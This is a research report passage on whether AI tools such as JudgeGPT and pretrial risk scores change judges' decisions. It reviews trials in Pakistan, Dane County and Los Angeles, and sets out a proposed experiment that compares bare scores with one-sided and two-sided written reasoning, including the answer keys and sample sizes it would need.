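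The improvement is uncertain. The comparison covers only 259 judges, and a joint test of both groups with JudgeGPT did not find a statistically significant effect on quality (p = 0.19). The judges' submissions may not be typical of their work. Unless there were many ties, the 42% figure means that the control group's later opinions were worse than its earlier ones, so part of the gap would come from an unexplained decline in that group.

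More importantly for a court, the raters saw only the opinions. An opinion based on a misread bank statement can be clear, well organized and persuasive, and the raters couldn't notice the mistake without the case file. The researchers found no significant change in the length or readability of the opinions, or in bias toward women or Muslims in their language, but these measures also don't show whether the right party won.

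### What judges asked for

The chat logs are more direct evidence of what JudgeGPT did for the judges. Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to sort the requests by what the judges seemed to want.

| What the judge wanted | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Nearly 60% | Precedents for dismissing an application for an injunction |
| A task the judge had fully specified | About a fifth | A simpler version of a judgment for the litigants |
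| Substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasons | About a fifth | Whether the accused in a smuggling case should get bail |

The requests in the second row are closest to the procedure in Shenzhen, where the judge decides first and the model then writes. The classifier's example of such a request begins with the judge stating that the defendant is acquitted. Training seems to have made these requests more common. But in the first and third rows, judges asked for things that could still influence the decision. So judges in Pakistan used the same tool both before and after deciding, and the third view describes only part of their use.

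Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not treat JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is a fair description of most requests, but in a fifth of them users handed over substantive work. If that share held across all 135,021 conversations that users had with JudgeGPT by May 2026, they handed over substantive work in about 27,000. A request for information can matter just as much to the outcome. A judge who asks whether a claim was filed too late, and believes the answer, may need nothing more to dismiss the case.

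The targeted course warned judges against asking the model open-ended legal questions, because its answers to them are more likely to include made-up information. Judges who took the course asked fewer such questions than judges who received generic training, and used JudgeGPT more for improving and summarizing text. Open-ended legal questions were still the most common use, at about 40% of the average judge's conversations.

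The classifier used only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's answers. Its labels therefore can't show whether an answer was right, or whether a judge who specified a result had got it from an earlier answer. They also don't show what the judge did next.

### Whether JudgeGPT changed who won

One judge described to JudgeGPT a dispute between two brothers over a business that one of them said had belonged to their late father, and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" To find out whether the answer affected the result, a researcher would need to know which brother the judge favored before asking, which one the answer favored, and who won. The platform stored its conversations, and someone might be able to find the judgment, but nobody recorded what the judge thought beforehand, so researchers can't calculate a switch rate for this trial.

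Over-reliance is harder still to measure, because someone would also have to establish which answers were wrong. The researchers don't report how often JudgeGPT was wrong. Geo News' *AI use in judicial rulings can lead to erroneous judgments* (2026) reports that Salahuddin Ahmed, a Pakistani barrister, warned that using AI in judicial rulings could lead to erroneous judgments. This is one lawyer's opinion, and the trial's main outcome could not show whether he is right, because erroneous rulings also count as resolved cases.

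The research on risk scores has nearly the opposite strengths. In Dane County, researchers could estimate how often the judge switched decisions and whether errors became rarer, but they did not set out to measure whether the PSA helped the court get through more cases. The 5.6-point rise in agreement with the PSA there is therefore not comparable to the 6.3% rise in resolved cases in Pakistan, which measures how many cases courts completed rather than what judges decided.

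All three views are also compatible with faster courts. A judge who ignores a model's opinions, as the first view expects, can still save hours by having it correct her grammar. On the second view, she might finish sooner because a persuasive answer settled her doubts, and on the third, because she no longer had to struggle with a decision she couldn't justify in writing. The number of resolved cases would rise in all three situations, so a rise doesn't show which one occurred.

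The trial also had no group that received a score or a bare recommendation instead of prose. The control group had no JudgeGPT, so even perfect records of every decision would have shown only the combined effect of the tool's search engine, footnotes and written answers, not whether the written reasons persuaded judges more than a number would have.

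## An experiment that would compare a score with written reasoning

To find out whether written reasons persuade judges more than a number does, researchers would have to give different judges the same cases and vary only the advice. In this experiment, which has not been run, each judge would read a set of short civil files and grant or deny a motion in each. Each judge would stay in one of four conditions for all the files.

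| Condition | What the judge gets with the file |
|---|---|
| No advice | Nothing |
| Bare recommendation | "Grant the motion", with a score of, say, 8 out of 10 |
| One-sided reasoning | The same recommendation and score, plus two pages of argument for it |
| Two-sided reasoning | The same recommendation and score, plus one page of argument for each side |

The researchers make the recommendation right in some cases and wrong in others.

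### What each pair of conditions isolates

Comparing no advice with the bare recommendation shows how much the recommendation alone changes judges' decisions, much as in Dane County. Comparing the bare recommendation with one-sided reasoning shows what the reasons add, which is where the first and second views differ. Comparing one-sided with two-sided reasoning shows whether the opposing argument helps judges reject bad advice. In that last comparison, both groups must see the recommendation and read about the same amount of text, because otherwise length or a missing recommendation could explain the difference.

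A court considering buying a drafting tool might care most about the comparison between judges who receive no advice and judges who receive one-sided reasoning, since that is the choice it faces. But this comparison can't show whether the reasons mattered or a one-line answer would have had the same effect.

The 8 out of 10 in this design would express how likely the ruling is to be legally correct, which a PSA score does not measure. Researchers could use bail cases and real PSA scores instead, but then they would have no correct answers to compare the decisions with.

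The experimenters also have to decide what the memo may contain. If it cites a ruling that the other judges never see, the experiment can't separate the effect of the new information from the effect of the memo's persuasion. Giving every judge the same rulings solves this problem, but finding a ruling the judge didn't know may be the most useful thing a research tool does. A second version of the experiment could therefore let the memo add new authorities.

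### Recording confidence and timing

Judges should rate their confidence in each ruling from 0 to 100. If a memo raises a judge's confidence in a wrong ruling from 60 to 95, her decision stays the same, but she may be harder to persuade at the next hearing. Confidence ratings also help to interpret switches, because changing a ruling is a smaller shift for a judge who was barely leaning one way.

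*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), another version of the Los Angeles study, recorded confidence in this way. Students with the tool were 2.6 points more confident than those without it, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.11), and it was smaller than their gain in accuracy. So the tool did not obviously make them overconfident, at least on average.

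Deciding when to show judges the advice is harder. If judges rule once before they see it and again afterwards, researchers can observe every switch. But a judge who has committed herself to a ruling may defend it, so this procedure could reduce switching. If judges get the advice with the file, researchers have to infer the switch rate from the difference between groups, as in the Dane County estimate.

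Since judges seem to use language models both before and after deciding, researchers should also randomize when judges receive the advice. In each condition with advice, half the judges would get it with the case file and half after a first ruling. Half the judges without advice would also rule twice, to show how often judges correct themselves unaided.

### Why the two switch rates matter more than the total

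The hypothetical 1,000 cases from the start included 200 in which the judge was wrong and the advice right, and 100 in which the judge was right and the advice wrong. The table applies the net-change formula to those counts and to the same counts swapped, which might occur with a poor tool or a very good judge.

| Switch rate, right advice | Switch rate, wrong advice | Net change, 200 and 100 cases | Net change, 100 and 200 cases |
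|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | +10 | −10 |
| 50% | 50% | +50 | −50 |
| 50% | 10% | +90 | +30 |
| 10% | 50% | −30 | −90 |

If the rate is 50% in both groups, judges correct 100 wrong decisions and change 50 correct ones to wrong, a net gain of 50 correct decisions. If the sizes of the two groups were reversed, the same rates would produce a net loss of 50. Raising both rates together therefore increases the tool's existing net gain or loss.

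If reasons instead make judges switch more often to right advice but no more often to wrong advice, the court makes more correct decisions even with the poor tool. It makes fewer, even with the good tool, if reasons increase only the switches to wrong advice.

Researchers choose how often the advice in an experiment is wrong, and that choice could largely determine whether the result is a net gain or a net loss. The two switch rates are the useful result, because a court can combine them with its own tool's record.

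This assumes that judges would behave the same way if the advice were wrong less often. That may be false if, as Raji and Liu suggest, judges respond to how often they get advice and how often it fails. For example, the rate at which a judge follows conflicting advice might rise linearly from 10% when almost none of her cases come with advice to 30% when all of them do. She would then follow it 20% of the time if half her cases came with advice.

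For this reason, Raji and Liu recommend randomizing judges as well as cases. When they reassigned the Dane County cases to simulated judges, the estimated effect of the PSA changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges followed the model's assumptions, so this result shows how large the problem could be, and real judges may be steadier. The result is still a good reason to keep each judge in one condition and to give some judges wrong advice in one case out of six and others in half of their cases.

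### Making an answer key

To calculate both switch rates, researchers need to know the correct answer to every case. One way is to take a sound memo and plant an error of law, such as leaving out a newer decision that narrowed an older one. The researchers then know what is wrong and can compare errors that are easy to find with ones that are hard to find. The error has to reverse the memo's recommendation, because a memo with an invented citation can still recommend the right ruling.

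Planted errors may also be easier to catch than errors a model makes on its own. A researcher who changes one paragraph may make it inconsistent with the rest of the memo, while a model that starts from a mistaken premise can write a whole memo that is consistent with it. Researchers could instead collect memos containing a current model's own errors, but someone would first have to establish that they were errors.

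Another way is to use questions with a settled legal answer, though judges don't always give that answer. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had 61 federal judges decide a car accident case and randomly varied the applicable law. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions. In the paper's 2021 draft, they also reported that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap on damages.

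If a judge ignored a memo that correctly recommended the cap, the experiment would record under-reliance, whether she had misread the law or had thought the cap unjust and looked for a way around it. Eric Posner, a law professor, discussed this difficulty in an April 2026 lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. In a case about which state's law applied, judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors, while AI models made none. But law students, like the models, apply rules rigidly, and Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Researchers could ask each judge to explain in a sentence why she rejected the advice, which would separate some of the mistakes from the deliberate departures.

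Using only settled questions would also leave out the close cases, where judges may most want help. A panel of experienced judges could decide each of those cases without seeing the advice or knowing what the participants did, and the majority's decision would count as the correct answer. If each member is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 94% of the time, and a majority of five about 97%. But lawyers with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, so the actual figures would be lower.

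Annotators can disagree even on mostly factual questions. Worledge and colleagues built their answer key from the majority of three trained annotators. The annotators agreed 85% of the time on whether the file proved the date of the last payment and the creditor had sued in time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.56, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 66% agreement. On a question such as whether a delay was excusable, a panel might split evenly, and the answer key would have to record that split to be accurate. Researchers could still measure how far advice moves judges in such cases, but they couldn't say whether the movement was good or bad.

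A language model would be a cheaper panel, but probably a poor one. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that when language models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, another model's grades differed substantially from those of human examiners. The models tested are old by now, but a model with the same blind spots as the memo writer would still be poorly suited to deciding whether the memo was right.

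### Why testing the model doesn't test the judge

In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) tested whether legal doctrine makes a language model's output more reliable. Despite the title, this is a different question from the one in this report. They gave seven models the facts of 13 cases on freedom of assembly and asked them to predict, with reasons, whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then checked the predictions against the Court's decisions.

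Given only the facts, the models were right about 73% of the time. Adding an outline of the Court's four-step test made no significant difference. Passages retrieved from the Court's guide raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, and a structured map of its concepts and precedents raised it by 14. The best method had another model combine both into a plan for the analysis, which raised accuracy by 23 points, to about 96%.

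The 4,914 observations came from only 13 cases, and five of the models might have been trained on the decisions. The two that could not have been trained on them improved from about 71% to 92%, so memorization doesn't explain the whole gain.

No judge read any of this output, so the study helps with the case counts in the formula but provides no switch rates. Suppose a human judge is right 85% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the model is right 73% of the time, then in 1,000 cases there are about 110 where only the model is right and about 230 where only the judge is right. If the model is right 96% of the time, those counts are 144 and 34. If she switches in half of all disagreements, she makes 60 fewer correct decisions with the weaker model and 55 more with the stronger one. If she never switches, the model's 23-point improvement has no effect on her decisions.

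Better doctrine might also change how often she switches. A memo that follows the Court's own steps and cites its paragraphs will look more authoritative, whether or not its conclusion is right. Engel and colleagues scored the quality of responses, largely using grades from other models, and these scores only weakly predicted whether a response's conclusion was correct (AUC 0.60). A judge who trusted the better-argued memo might not do much better than those scores, though she might notice weaknesses that the graders missed.

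Engel and Hermstrüwer have each worked on experiments with people, but not on this comparison. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) studied how people used machine advice on bail. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) had 7,651 participants evaluate decisions by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm. Their evaluations measure how fair the procedure looks to outsiders, who may find it fair even when the judge follows bad advice.

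*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared GPT-4o with 31 federal judges on the same simulated appeal, without giving the judges the model's advice. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students had done, while the judges responded to sympathy for the defendant rather than to precedent. Students may therefore be poor substitutes for judges in the four-condition experiment, though they are easier to recruit.

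### How many judges it would take

Suppose judges follow wrong advice 20% of the time when they see a bare recommendation, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 35% when they also see reasons. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (the power), the standard approximation gives:

decisions per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 135

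This calculation treats every decision as independent. Six decisions by one judge provide less information than six by different judges, because some judges are more trusting than others. If decisions by the same judge have a correlation of 0.1, the number needed per condition is multiplied by 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, which gives about 203 decisions. That requires 34 judges per condition, or 136 in all.

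For this experiment, 136 judges are enough only if all six of each judge's cases come with wrong advice. If three of the six come with right advice, the experiment needs 54 judges per condition, or 216 in all. Giving each judge twelve cases, half with wrong advice, would keep the total at 136 but take twice as long.

Some of the other questions need even more judges. To show that reasons raised switching to right advice from 20% to 35% and left switching to wrong advice at 20%, researchers would need about 247 decisions of each kind per condition, before allowing for correlation. Showing that reasons make no difference would also take many judges. If 34 judges per condition followed wrong advice exactly 20% of the time with and without reasons, the 95% interval for the difference would still range from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 10. Narrowing that to 5 points either way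 would take about 123 judges per condition, even with six wrong-advice cases each.

Past experiments with federal judges have been far smaller. *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016) reports an experiment with 32 judges, who each spent 55 minutes on one appeal. Klerman and Spamann had 61 judges. If those judges were split into two groups and made one decision each, the smallest rise from 20% that researchers could reliably detect would be to about 53%. Their judges had 50 minutes for the case, so six cases at that pace would take five hours.

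There are enough judges elsewhere to run this experiment. Mehmood and colleagues randomized 1,559 judges through Pakistan's judicial academy, and an academy that already teaches a course on AI could use the exercise as one session of that course. The case files would have to be short, so they would be less like the files in real litigation.

### Results that would favor each view

The first view predicts low switch rates with or without reasons. If judges in both groups switched in about 20% of disagreements, and the sample was large enough to rule out more than a small increase from adding reasons, the research on risk scores would look like a good guide to how judges respond to written reasoning.

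If the second view is correct, one-sided reasoning should make judges switch to right and wrong advice more often, by similar amounts, and adding the opposing argument should reduce the switches to wrong advice. If the reasoning made judges switch more often only when the advice was right, both views would be mistaken. Judges would be telling good arguments from bad ones, and courts would have a reason to prefer memos to scores.

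The third view predicts little switching when the advice arrives after a first ruling. It also predicts that judges whose first ruling was wrong, and who then read a memo that agreed with it, would become more confident and correct themselves less often than judges who got no advice. If memos had the same effect whenever they arrived, the view would be much weaker.

The experiment would be weakest on this last test. If 34 judges decide six cases each and are wrong at first in 15% of them, that makes about 31 wrong first rulings per condition. If the memo is wrong half the time, it agrees with about 15 of those rulings, or fewer if half the judges see the advice first. Detecting a fall in self-correction from 20% to 5% would take about 73 such rulings. Researchers could choose harder cases to get more wrong first rulings, or run a separate experiment in which a model writes up whatever the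 judge has decided.

### What a simulated case leaves out

The Los Angeles study suggests how far a simulation can differ from a working court. In a random sample of 100 requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented judgment. The court had rejected none of the 100 on the requirements the researchers checked. In the simulation, students without the tool rejected 79% of the cases with such defects. The students had an explicit checklist and up to ten minutes per case, and they knew that researchers were watching. An experiment would probably make judges more careful too, so it could understate how often they follow wrong advice at the end of a long day.

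Consent adds to the problem because researchers can hardly plant legal errors without telling judges beforehand that some of the advice may be wrong, and a judge who has heard that will look for errors. Real tools come with similar warnings, but judges may stop paying attention to them after months of good memos. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that their four-hour study could not show whether people come to rely on the tool too much or too little over weeks and months.

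A simulated case also can't reproduce the consequences of the decision. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to imitate high stakes with money. Participants became more sensitive to the machine's advice when they were paid to follow it, but not when they were paid for correct answers. If judges are similar, a court could increase their reliance on the draft by measuring how quickly they clear cases or by expecting an explanation whenever they depart from it, and no experiment with invented parties would reveal that effect.
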